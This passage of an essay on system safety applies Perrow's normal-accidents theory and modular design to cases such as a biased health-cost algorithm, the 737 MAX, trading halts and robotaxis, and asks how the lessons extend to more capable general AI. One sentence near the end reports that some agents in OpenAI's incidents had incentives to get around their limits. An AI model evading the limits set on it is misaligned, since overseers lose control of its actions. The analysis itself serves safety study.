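In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that systems that combine surprising interactions with little time to respond will eventually have serious accidents, however careful people are. A university has many surprising interactions, but it has time to sort out a mix-up over exam rooms. The lander had both features. Its false signal came from an unplanned interaction, and it had only seconds left to fall, while a radio message from Earth took more than ten minutes to arrive. The flash crash also fits his description well.

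Perrow's theory is hard to test, because people tend to notice how tightly coupled a system was only after it has failed. Some organisations also have fewer accidents than the theory suggests. Researchers who studied American aircraft carriers found very few serious accidents, even though conditions were both complex and tightly coupled. Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow and thinks engineers can design systems to prevent many such accidents if they look for hazards in the whole system.

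*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that selected patients for extra medical care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients in the United States spend much less than white patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated how ill they were. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong people. Kroll and colleagues argue that testing an AI model's accuracy, fairness or alignment tests only a component, and can't establish that the system using it is safe. They add that treating a large general model as one component makes interactions harder to see, because so many of them happen inside it.

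### Using modules to loosen the coupling

Dividing a system into parts can prevent accidents of this kind as well as cause them. If the parts can work separately for a while, people have time to notice a fault in one before it reaches the others. In the tyre factory, a week's supply of rubber in the warehouse would let the presses keep running while somebody corrects a buying agent's mistake.

With this in mind, the Danish agency divided its software into small programs that respond to events and depend very little on each other. A team leader told Asatiani and colleagues that he preferred "an ordered chaos" to "a chaotic order". The designers intended that if one program made a bad decision, the others would be less likely to act on it and staff could quickly stop it from spreading. The study does not measure how often this worked.

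The trading halts loosen coupling in another way, by adding time. But when trading in one share pauses, every program that needs its price has to do without it, as happened in August 2015. A warehouse full of rubber costs money, and competitors who keep less can sell tyres more cheaply, so companies tend to remove slack during the years when nothing goes wrong.

A module can also carry a hazard into a new system. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX aircraft and told regulators that its good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft. Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences, and fatal accidents followed. Modular design is attractive partly because tested parts can be reused, but a test shows only that a part is safe in surroundings like those where it was tested.

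### How far a more capable system would differ

None of these systems is both general and more capable than the people responsible for it. The signature model does one job that any case worker can do. The taxis may drive better than people, but a passenger can tell when one has entered a building site. Trading programs are much faster than people, but anyone can see that a large company's shares should not cost a cent. In each case the people responsible could recognise a bad result, even when they couldn't explain it.

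The petrol stations are a partial exception and may be a better guide to future cases. The programs were simple, but their combined effect was so gradual that it took a large study to detect. If a general system advised thousands of companies on strategy, its effect on the economy could be harder to measure than the price of petrol, and there might be no similar economy without the system to use as a comparison.

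The good records also depend on repetition. Human drivers crash often enough for Waymo to show by comparison that its taxis are safer, and most crashes are small enough for the company to survive and learn from them. People can't build such a record for a failure that would be disastrous the first time.

The taxis and the Danish models had no incentive to get around their limits, unlike some of the agents in OpenAI's incidents. Human traders do, which makes finance the closest of these cases to a capable system under pressure to succeed. Sarao's orders looked ordinary but were illegal because he intended to cancel them, which no order check could detect. The authorities had complete records of his trades but still took almost five years to charge him.
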